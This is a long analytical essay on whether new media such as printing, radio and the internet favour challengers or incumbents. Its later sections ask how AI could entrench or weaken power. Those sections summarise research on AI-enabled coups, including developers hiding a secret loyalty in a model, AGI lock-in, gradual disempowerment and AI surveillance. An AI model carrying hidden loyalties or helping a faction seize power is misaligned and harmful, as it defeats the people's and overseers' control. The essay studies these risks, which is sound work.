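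The share drops below half at ten years, so the median window lasts ten years. The usual formula gives a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 42 years for the median. Clark and colleagues note that these curves are least reliable at the far end, where few patients remain. Here, the curve after ten years depends on three printing cases.

If 67% of cases have a window and 78% of windows last more than five years, challengers have about a 52% chance of a lead that lasts more than five years. Their chance of a lead of more than ten years is about 26%.

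The method assumes that cases leave the study for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. Clark and colleagues call this *uninformative* censoring and say that violating the assumption matters little when few cases drop out. But three of the ten cases here dropped out, all because the challengers overthrew or outlasted the incumbent. Challengers probably win more often where the incumbent is slow to respond. If so, these three windows would have lasted longer than average, and the estimate is too short.

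### Closures per year of observation

A simpler method assumes that an open window is equally likely to close in any year, however long it has been open. Engineers make the same assumption about machine failures. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the American standards agency, estimates the average time to failure as the total running time divided by the number of failures. Machines that are still running add to the total time but not to the failures, so the formula works for censored cases.

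The ten windows were open for 141 years in total, and seven closed:

141 / 7 = 20.1 years.

Multiplying this average by NIST's factors for seven failures and 90% confidence, 0.5324 and 2.1307, gives a range of 11 to 43 years for the average. If the closing rate is constant, half of all windows close within 69% of the average time, or about 14 years.

The formula can set a minimum for the average length of a window even when none has closed. No window closed in the German cities during 38 years of observation. Multiplying 38 by NIST's factor for zero failures, 0.3338, gives a minimum of 12.7 years. If such windows closed after less than 12.7 years on average, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing one close in those 38 years.

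The constant-rate assumption fits these cases badly. Four of the seven windows since 1900 ended within about fifteen months, in either capture or victory, and the other three lasted eight to ten years, so an average of the two groups describes neither.

### Changing the cases and the rules

The average is sensitive to which cases are in the table. Removing one case at a time gives averages ranging from 14.7 years, without the German cities, to 23.5 years, without Syria. The median stays at ten years whichever single case is removed, but this is partly a coincidence. Two windows lasted ten years and none closed between 10 and 31 years, so removing both Russia and American radio raises the median to 31.

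Changing the rules has a much larger effect:

| Way of counting | Years observed | Closures | Average length, constant rate (90% range) | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 141 | 7 | 20 (11–43) | 10 |
| Starting from availability | 393 | 7 | 56 (30–120) | 30 |
| Treating the challengers' victories as closures | 141 | 10 | 14 (8–26) | 8 |
| Without printing | 30 | 5 | 6 (3–15) | 8 |
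| Without printing, and with Weibo and VK in place of the Chinese and Russian internet | 16 | 5 | 3.2 (1.5–8) | 1.8 |
| One case per medium, internet from 2003 to 2010 | 60 | 3 | 20 (8–73) | 10 |
| One case per medium, phones and internet from 2001 and still open in 2025 | 77 | 2 | 38.5 (12–217) | 42 |

The last two rows merge countries so that each medium counts once. They differ only in how they treat phones and the internet. One row treats the window as closed, because Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that internet access no longer increased protest after 2010. The other treats it as still open, because phones were still helping protesters fill the streets in 2025. The median is ten years if the window has closed and 42 if it is still open.

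The rows without printing are more relevant to a new medium today. Their estimates run from under two years to eight, and the margin of error for the median of eight years runs from eight months to ten years. This range rules out a window of several decades in most countries, but it is too wide to show whether a window would last through two elections or close before the first.

### Ways the estimate could mislead

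Historians remember the Reformation and the Arab uprisings, but quiet captures leave little for researchers to find, as Dragu and Lupu warned. If just five of them are missing from the list, the share of cases with a window falls from 67% to 50%, and if fifteen are missing, it falls to 33%. The window lengths are biased upward for a similar reason, since a window has to stay open long enough for a movement to grow before anyone can date its start.

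The cases also influenced one another. Luther's theses set off the German, Venetian and English windows, and the uprisings in Egypt and Syria belonged to one regional wave, so the ten windows amount to about seven separate episodes. The ranges above are calculated as if all ten were independent, so they understate the uncertainty.

A government that responds late need not have been slow to learn. Venice is the best example, because its government resisted papal pressure until it lost its foreign allies in 1547, then set up a heresy court within months. So for about thirty of Venice's 42 years, the government did not want to censor. Russia's ten years probably also include some when the government saw no need to block foreign platforms that most people used for entertainment.

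Counting from a protest can also understate how long a government took to build its controls, because a government that responds quickly may have prepared for years. Iran's count is eight months, in 2009 and 2010, but it had required filtering since 2001.

### Whether windows are shrinking

The three printing windows lasted 31 years or more, and no later one lasted more than ten. A *logrank test* compares how many windows closed in each group with how many would have closed if the groups were alike. Two printing windows closed, compared with an expected 4.4, and five later ones closed, compared with an expected 2.6. The simple version of the test that Clark and colleagues use gives a score of 3.6, just under the 3.8 usually required for statistical significance. A version with a more exact variance gives 5.4, which is above that threshold. Both versions assume that the windows are independent,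 but the three printing windows may not be, because they all belong to one religious upheaval.

When the cases without a window count as zero, the average window is 22 years for printing, 0 for the telegraph, 5 for radio, at least 1 for cassettes and 4 for the internet. There is then no downward trend after printing. The cases also don't support Schneier's opposite claim, that the gap is widening, because the longest internet window only matches Father Coughlin's ten years on American radio.

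Old records may also make early windows seem longer than they were. Journalists and engineers documented Syria's window as it happened, so researchers can date it to within weeks, but a two-month window in 1520 would probably have left no trace.

Research on how countries adopt technologies seems at first to support the idea that these windows are shrinking. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. It uses the shape of each technology's growth curve in a country to estimate how long after its invention the technology arrived there. Use rises most steeply soon after arrival, so a curve that is still steep indicates a late arrival.

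The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn add that this trend cannot continue forever.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies. The average lags are 51 years for the telegraph and the telephone, 14 for mobile phones, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G networks. The 4G figure is probably too low, because the data end in 2023, only 14 years after the first commercial service, and so the average omits the long lags of countries that had not yet adopted it.

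The telegraph fits this trend well, and neither study includes radio. But the lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country, by anyone, while a window depends on the gap between challengers and incumbents within a country. The telegraph took 51 years to reach the average country, yet challengers in Britain and France had no window because the state controlled the telegraph from the start. The internet took six years to reach the average country, and challengers in Russia had a ten-year window. If a technology reaches a country sooner, both sides get it sooner, and the gap between them may stay the same.

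### What separates long windows from short ones

In all five cases where challengers had no window of advantage, they could use the medium only through someone who answered to the state. Spanish printers needed a permit, German broadcasters needed a licence, and telegraph users had to hand their messages to a clerk. These were choke points because officials could refuse one user and still serve others.

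Being able to switch off the whole medium is much less useful. Egypt's licensed providers cut off nearly the entire country, but the blackout also hit people who had stayed at home. Britain's telegraph law had the same drawback because, as The Spectator noted in July 1848, a takeover lasted at least a week.

Who owns a medium can matter as much as how it works. Scientific American's *Morse Telegraph in France* noted in 1858 that the French government controlled every telegraph in the country. *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* reports that 75 American companies were running 21,147 miles of wire in 1851. An American opposition movement refused by one company could have tried another, at least on the busier routes. Studying whether any did would be a good test of whether the telegraph's design or European government control shut challengers out.

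The windows were longest where authority was divided. The emperor could not make German princes enforce his ban, and the pope could not make Venice enforce his until it needed his help. American radio stations had many owners, who took until 1939 to agree on a common rule. In England the crown wanted control from the start but had nobody to enforce it in the printing shops until it chartered the Stationers' Company.

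Motive helps explain why the modern windows fall into two groups. The governments of Syria and Iran faced crowds demanding their removal, and both were using the internet against protesters within months. China and Russia, where windows lasted eight and ten years, faced smaller or less sustained threats for much of that time. Some windows also stayed open longer because closing them had drawbacks for the government. Russia abandoned its first ban on Telegram after the ban disrupted shops and banks, and China tolerated Weibo partly because officials learned from it.

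These patterns come from sorting fifteen cases after seeing how they turned out, so they are hypotheses for a larger study to test. The factors also overlap, since a government that fears for its survival will make sacrifices that a secure one would not.

### Which of the three views fits best

Schneier is right about the order of events in most cases. Challengers had a lead in ten of fifteen, and incumbents captured the medium in seven of those ten. But his argument needs a typical delay, and the delays in these cases range from two months to 42 years. Cases in which the state used the medium first, such as the French telegraph, do not fit his account.

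Orwell's rule about cost is better at predicting whether a window opens. Outsiders gained nothing from expensive media in three of four cases, and the exception, Coughlin, needed thousands of small donations to stay on the air. Cheap media opened a window in nine of eleven cases. They failed to do so in Spain and the Ottoman Empire because rulers there had the authority to control the technology.

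Politics, which Diamond emphasises, best explains how long windows last. Reformers using the hand press had decades in Germany and no window in Spain, and Russians had ten years on the same social networks where Syrians had two months. Across all fifteen cases, counting those without a window as zero, the medium accounts for about 41% of the variation in length, and the rest lies between places that used the same technology. Sorting the cases at random into five groups of the same sizes as the media groups would account for about 29% on average, so knowing the medium adds little.

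## How AI could strengthen those already in power

Printing presses, radios and phones carried messages, but people still had to act on them. AI can also do some tasks itself, such as picking a face out of a crowd, reading a million messages or steering a drone. Several arguments that AI will favour incumbents depend on this difference, so the historical cases only partly test them. The comparison is closer for AI's choke points, the few companies that make the chips and run the data centres it needs.

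### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help them. Iran's army declared itself neutral in 1979, and soldiers' choices were decisive again in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this restraint:

1. Seizing or keeping power illegitimately takes the help of many people, chiefly soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse.
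2. Sufficiently capable AI could do those people's jobs.
3. A few people could control that AI.
4. Those few could therefore take or keep power without the help of anyone likely to refuse.

They describe three ways the third premise could come true. A head of state could deploy AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in a model that the army or the civil service later relies on. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

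Sitting dictators might gain even more from AI than plotters. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. Machines that always obeyed a dictator would protect him from coups by his own generals.

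There is some historical support for the first premise. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites extended the vote. It finds that many European countries did so around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and taxes to pay for them, and that employers increasingly needed educated workers. It finds less support for the idea that elites extended the vote because they feared armed citizens, since countries with more guns are not noticeably more democratic.

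But even if democracy began because those in power needed people, it may not depend on that need to continue. Costa Rica abolished its army after its 1948 civil war and has remained a democracy. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s without taking away anyone's vote. Both countries still needed workers and taxpayers, so these examples test only the military part of the argument.

The second premise is still far from true for soldiers. AI has advanced faster in office work than in physical work, so a ruler could probably replace clerks and analysts long before riot police. Even drones need people to maintain and supply them.

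The third premise is that AI will obey whoever runs it, but developers can train models to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend doing so. In a constitution published in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic asks its model Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The comparison has a weakness, because whoever controls a model can retrain it, and a general has no equivalent power over a soldier.

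### Revenue without taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. They say that if AI does most paid work, the money will come from AI companies and their customers instead. Governments will then have less reason to pay for schools, health or honest courts, and people without earnings will have little bargaining power to demand them.

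Drago and Laine model their argument on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and remain poorer than countries with varied economies. A government that sells oil does not need a prosperous population to tax. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

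But oil states have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers faced credible threats of revolt and provided public services to win support. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

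Drago and Laine accept these exceptions but doubt that autocracies could follow Oman's example. A ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and one with advanced AI might detect every plot and put down any revolt with drones. They think countries without strong democratic institutions would suffer the curse.

Norway suggests that a country can keep control of the money if it has working institutions before the money arrives. Pensioners in today's democracies are another counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich countries spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions, largely because older people vote. Voting can replace earning as a source of influence, provided that officials and soldiers respect election results, so the argument about taxes depends partly on the argument about coups.

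People can lose influence without anyone planning a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they cannot run without them. Voting and consumer choice are the visible ways people exert influence, but a state also needs citizens to pay taxes, serve in its security forces and apply its laws. As AI takes over this work, each organisation can keep pursuing growth or security with less regard for what people want. Small improvements in AI could be enough to cause this, because competition would push organisations to adopt each one.

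*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that both scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose control. But mass unemployment could cut the sales that pay for new data centres, or lead voters to block their construction. Drago and Laine respond to the objection about sales by arguing that companies and states could trade with one another and ignore consumers. The objection about voters is harder to answer, because people would still have influence in the early years.

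### Watching everyone

Surveillance used to take a great deal of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, together roughly one for every 60 people. AI has made surveillance much cheaper. People speak about 16,000 words a day, or some 21,000 *tokens* (the word fragments a language model processes). In 2025 several companies charged $0.10 per million tokens for a cheap model to read text. By a rough estimate, reading everything one person says would cost less than a dollar a year at that price, and doing the same for 16 million East Germans would cost about $12 million. Recording and transcribing speech would cost more, but people now type much of what they say to one another.

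The argument for entrenchment also assumes that the software can pick out opponents and that officials will act on its findings. Picking out opponents is hard when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is secretly organising against the government, and the software catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a country of 16 million, it would correctly flag 1,584 people and wrongly flag about 160,000, so about 99% of those flagged would not be organisers.

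An autocracy may tolerate that error rate, even though a democracy would not. Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records on residents and flags people as suspicious. According to the *China Cables*, official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706.

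The last premise failed in East Germany. The Stasi knew about the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched, but the security forces did not shoot. The government would have learned little new from cheap surveillance.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He expects people to evade any AI less intelligent than a human by speaking indirectly. This was a reasonable point about the filters that Chinese users fooled with the pun "river crab", which only human censors understood. The argument is much weaker now, because current language models usually understand puns and allusions.

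Democracies use these tools too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems: the platform in Xinjiang, Russia's Sfera, Israel's Lavender, the Dutch SlimmeCheck, facial-recognition vans in Britain and Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States. They found that democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that help authoritarian practices, including police use of data that officials had collected for other purposes, weak rules against misuse and staff who ignored the steps meant to ensure human oversight. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government.

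The researchers also found that splitting a system among many bodies did not make it safe, because each body could leave responsibility to the others. This complicates the lesson from printing, where divided authority protected outsiders because printers in other towns could reprint a pamphlet that one city had banned. Police forces that buy their cameras separately can still pool what the cameras record. The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because English-language documents existed, and describes how they work without measuring their effects.

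### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese local governments bought facial recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether having it reduced later unrest.

"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news articles. It also uses 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies, drawn from about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

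When a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a county or larger) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. Purchases hardly rose in the quarters before the unrest, so officials do not seem to have been preparing for it.

Places with more unrest might have bought more technology anyway, so the researchers used weather as an instrument. They recorded 18 conditions, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and noted whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Software then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest that followed from the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. After buying AI, they hired fewer police, a larger share of them for desk jobs.

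Measuring whether the AI worked was harder, because agencies bought most of it where unrest was common. A simple comparison would make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, in prefectures with more and less AI:

| What a prefecture had more of, by one standard deviation | Change in the effect of favourable weather on unrest |
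|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security agencies | Cut by a quarter |
| Facial recognition and cameras together | Cut by about half |
| Cameras alone | No reliable change |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No reliable change |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | No reliable change |

The last two rows address rival explanations. If well-run local governments both bought AI and had fewer protests, the hospitals' purchases should also have predicted fewer protests. If earlier protests had led to a general crackdown, earlier unrest should have predicted fewer protests too.

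The evidence that purchases of AI surveillance follow unrest is stronger than the evidence that they reduce it. In the simplest version of the test for whether they reduce unrest, the result meets only a loose standard of statistical significance, though it meets the usual one after adjusting for population. The researchers found chance variation in the weather but not in who bought AI. Officials who buy surveillance might also suppress news of protests, which would make unrest seem to fall. The researchers think this is unlikely because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently.

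The security contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Government spending on repression therefore funded better technology, including commercial products, and other governments could then buy it.

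Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable, and their data end in 2020, before governments had capable language models. Even so, they measured a gain for an incumbent government from AI, and it came before any opposition movement had used the technology on a large scale. The electric telegraph in France likewise helped the government before its opponents made wide use of it.

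### What governments do with language models

Most of the evidence on language models concerns governments' attempts to use them, and there is little on the results. In *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (March 2025), TechCrunch described a database of 133,000 examples that somebody had assembled to teach a language model which Chinese posts to flag. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers demanding money from businesses. The human censors of 2011 concentrated on possible gatherings. If a model read every post, a shortage of human readers would no longer force censors to be selective.

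In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government. Some users had asked for help designing software to scan foreign social networks for political and religious content. One had asked for a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in Xinjiang. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit reports on a wider operation to harass the Chinese government's critics abroad.

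These reports cover only OpenAI's users, and Chinese officials have good domestic models, so outsiders probably cannot see most official use. The requests also do not show that any of the software worked.

*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published more than twice as many articles a day on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them as persuasive as before. This increase in output per worker is valuable to a government that already pays for propaganda. AI helps opponents write more as well, so the study alone cannot show which side gains more.

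### Could a regime become permanent?

Even the most successful incumbents in the historical cases eventually lost control. England's licensing system lapsed in 1695, and Venetian presses went back to printing banned books. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could prevent such losses of control. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can.

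Regimes usually change because leaders die, successors want something else, subordinates disobey or foreigners invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that computers can store a detailed record of a regime's aims and correct copying errors indefinitely. AGI systems, which would not age, could interpret and enforce that record and check one another for drift from it. If the regime also had no rival strong enough to defeat it, its aims could last for millions of years. This would be the most extreme form of *entrenchment*, a concentration of power that the people under it can no longer reverse.

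The argument assumes that developers can give an AI system precise aims that it keeps in new situations, which they cannot yet do reliably. It also assumes that one regime gets far enough ahead to have no serious rival.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why AI could quickly strengthen those already in power. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. They expect a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten once AI can replace human researchers. A country or company with a one-year lead would then be ten years of ordinary research ahead. Elections and court cases would take as long as they do now, so the institutions that might object would respond too late. To prevent this, they recommend spreading data centres and the production of chip components across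 democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

Hanson doubts that a totalitarian regime could be permanent, mainly because freer competitors tend to overtake governments that spend money on spies, limit useful news and restrict contact with foreigners. He applies this argument to a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the rulers of a society of digital people could reset it to an earlier state whenever it seemed about to change. Hanson answers that resetting workers would also erase what they had learned about their current jobs, so any society that did it would fall behind. A comment below Hanson's post, apparently by Karnofsky, suggests resetting people's minds while keeping the results of their research.

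Competition constrains repressive regimes, but AI could loosen that constraint. If surveillance costs a dollar per person, it no longer puts a regime at much of a disadvantage. A weaker economy also does not always end a regime. North Korea fell far behind South Korea decades ago, and the Kim family still rules, partly because nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Hanson accepts that totalitarian rule could last where defence is much cheaper than attack, or under a world government with no competitors.

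### Do data and computing power favour closed systems?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer had earlier drawn a *J-curve* relating a country's openness to its stability. Democracies are stable because they are open, firm dictatorships because they are closed, and countries in between are the most likely to collapse. In *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation* (2025), he argues that AI will favour closed systems. He thinks the early internet helped open societies by spreading information widely, but that the advantage has since gone to whoever holds the largest collections of data. He argues that AI will increase this advantage as control of the best models becomes more concentrated, which would make closed systems the most stable kind.

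Bremmer does not expect this at once. He thinks both very closed and very open societies will become more fragile as AI first spreads. He also expects the United States to drift towards rule by a small group of technology magnates, so he does not think only dictators will benefit. Open-source models are his main hope for avoiding this.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that autocrats would use such tools well. In Marginal Revolution's *Is AI still going to be totalitarian?* (2022), he called autocracy a "high variance" form of government, capable of great successes and great failures because so little restrains it. China's ability to track its citizens had helped it contain Covid at first, but then let it persist with lockdowns after the virus had become too contagious to contain, at great cost to the economy.

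The government's retreat after the blank-paper protests a few months later supports Cowen's claim that better tools can produce bigger mistakes. But the Communist Party stayed in power and some of the protesters were arrested, so the retreat does not show that these mistakes endanger the regime. Cowen's argument is more useful for judging how well autocracies govern than how long they last.

Bremmer's case is also weaker on computing power than on data. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia. Computing power currently favours American companies over the most powerful closed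 state.

### The choke points in late 2026

Chips are the narrowest choke point. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Nobody can build an advanced chip factory in secret, whereas a printer in 1520 could buy a press from any competent carpenter.

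The US government already uses this choke point against China. Chinese developers had avoided its export limits by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), advanced chips have needed a US licence since 19 November if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the Chinese developer Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

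One powerful state is using the rule against another, so this does not directly show that governments can keep AI from their own opponents. The rule does show that officials can require permission even for computing power that a company rents, as they once did for radio transmitters. Such control works best against training a new model or running one for millions of people, and much less well against a model that someone has already downloaded.

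Companies that train AI models can also withhold them. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access to help them secure their software. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had good security reasons for the delay, but for two months the organisations it chose had a tool that nobody else could get.

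Governments have quickly regulated access to models. In August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, China began requiring public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules also required companies to uphold "core socialist values". Measured by the first two dates used for the earlier media, legal control of chatbots in China began almost as soon as the public could use them.

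The American approach is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

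These commitments concern how companies manage their own risks, so the accord is very different from the licensing system that England ran through the Stationers' Company, though both involve a small number of firms. A government that wanted to restrict what Americans could do with advanced AI would need to persuade or pressure about six companies. In Edmond's model, this is the situation in which more information helps a regime. The accord could also limit abuse, since an outside auditor might find a hidden loyalty in a model before anyone used it.

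### Companies as incumbents

The companies that control these choke points may become the incumbents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model. If each model helps to build its successor, the leading company could outpace its competitors and the officials who regulate it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said this process may need limits.

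Governments can still put strong pressure on companies. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The two sides went to court, and the department turned to other suppliers. A company's refusal to help with surveillance protects citizens only if its competitors refuse too.

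Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly argued instead for keeping people in control.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026) adds in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans and that Microsoft's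 Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. These companies all sell AI that makes decisions for its users and have a commercial interest in seeming the most trustworthy, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do.

Amodei distinguishes AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if AI only ever completes tasks. A government department might let AI assess benefit claims, then draft its regulations, then prepare its budget. After some years, the department might have no staff left who could tell whether the AI had done any of these tasks properly.

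## How AI could strengthen challengers

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Samuel Hammond expects AI to spread much faster through the private sector than through government, which would leave liberal states weaker relative to the rest of society. His starting point is that a government department can adopt AI only as fast as its rules, contracts and staff allow, while a citizen can open an account in an afternoon.

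### Governments that adopt last

Hammond's argument is based on *transaction costs*, the trouble and expense of finding people to deal with, bargaining with them and checking that they keep their word. Governments license taxis partly because passengers cannot easily check drivers. When technology cuts those costs, private companies can take over the job, as Uber and Lyft did with customer ratings. Hammond reports that taxis' share of the trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

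The law also restrains liberal governments more than companies. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the US Constitution would still protect suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but most private organisations would face no such limit.

The evidence that governments are slow to make use of AI is mixed. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose AI correctly identified fraudulent firms, but whose staff had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. But Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders report in *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) that federal agencies listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70% more than on the last list under President Joe Biden. Most entries are only about a sentence long, so the list doesn't show how well the systems work.

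One of Hammond's own historical examples also weakens his argument. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal government from 1817 to 1905. They found that the bureaucracy grew as railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, something AI makes easier still.

Even if states weaken, power may not pass to challengers. In Hammond's scenario for the 2040s, private cities and infrastructure companies have taken over many public functions, and some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations. Dissidents who no longer had to fear the police might then have to fear the private owners of the places where they live.

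Bullock and colleagues are more cautious than Hammond was when writing alone. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly equal in strength. AI as capable as people could push a country out of the corridor, towards an overbearing state or an absent one. Officials would use it to see what everyone is doing, while citizens and criminals would use it to set up complicated finances or false identities. This is a useful description of the contest, but it allows for either result, and Bullock and colleagues don't estimate how likely each one is.

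### Better-informed citizens

The political economist Andrew Hall compares AI with the printing press in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. Printing made information cheap, and AI can also find, analyse and explain it. He cites Snyder and Strömberg's study of American newspapers, in which heavier coverage taught voters more about their candidates and made legislators work harder.

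Hall would also like every citizen to have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, claims unclaimed benefits and checks what elected representatives do between elections. Politicians can pursue their own ends partly because voters have no time to watch them, a limit an AI delegate would not have.

Hall's own experiments show how far off this is. Models in Japan advised left-leaning voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. Agents that recommended how to vote on shareholder proposals changed their advice when the wording changed slightly. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

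Hall thinks researchers can fix these faults. Ownership is harder to fix, because the companies that make the models control the delegates. He asks whether an agent would file a complaint against the company that built it, and he concedes that AI is more centralised than printing was.

Schneier's view has moved in a similar direction. In 2013 he stressed that outsiders adopt new tools first, but in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) he and Sanders stress who controls the tools. In an interview with Jacobsen about the book, Sanders said that AI can benefit both the powerful and the powerless, but the powerful have many advantages in getting the most from it. He contrasted colleagues in Massachusetts, who use AI to help groups agree on policy proposals, with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it to plan his country's legislation. The ruler has the power to enact what AI drafts, which other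 users of the same chatbot lack.

*Democracy 2.0*, a book summary published by the Next Big Idea Club, says that AI gives upstart candidates skills that only well-funded campaigns could once afford. It also calls for governments to build "public AI", a publicly run alternative to the companies' models. Switzerland and Singapore have published models of this kind.

### How far downloadable models trail

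Most of these hopes assume that challengers can get good AI without anyone's permission. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while a closed model runs only on computers its developer controls. The useful measure is therefore how many months an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one.

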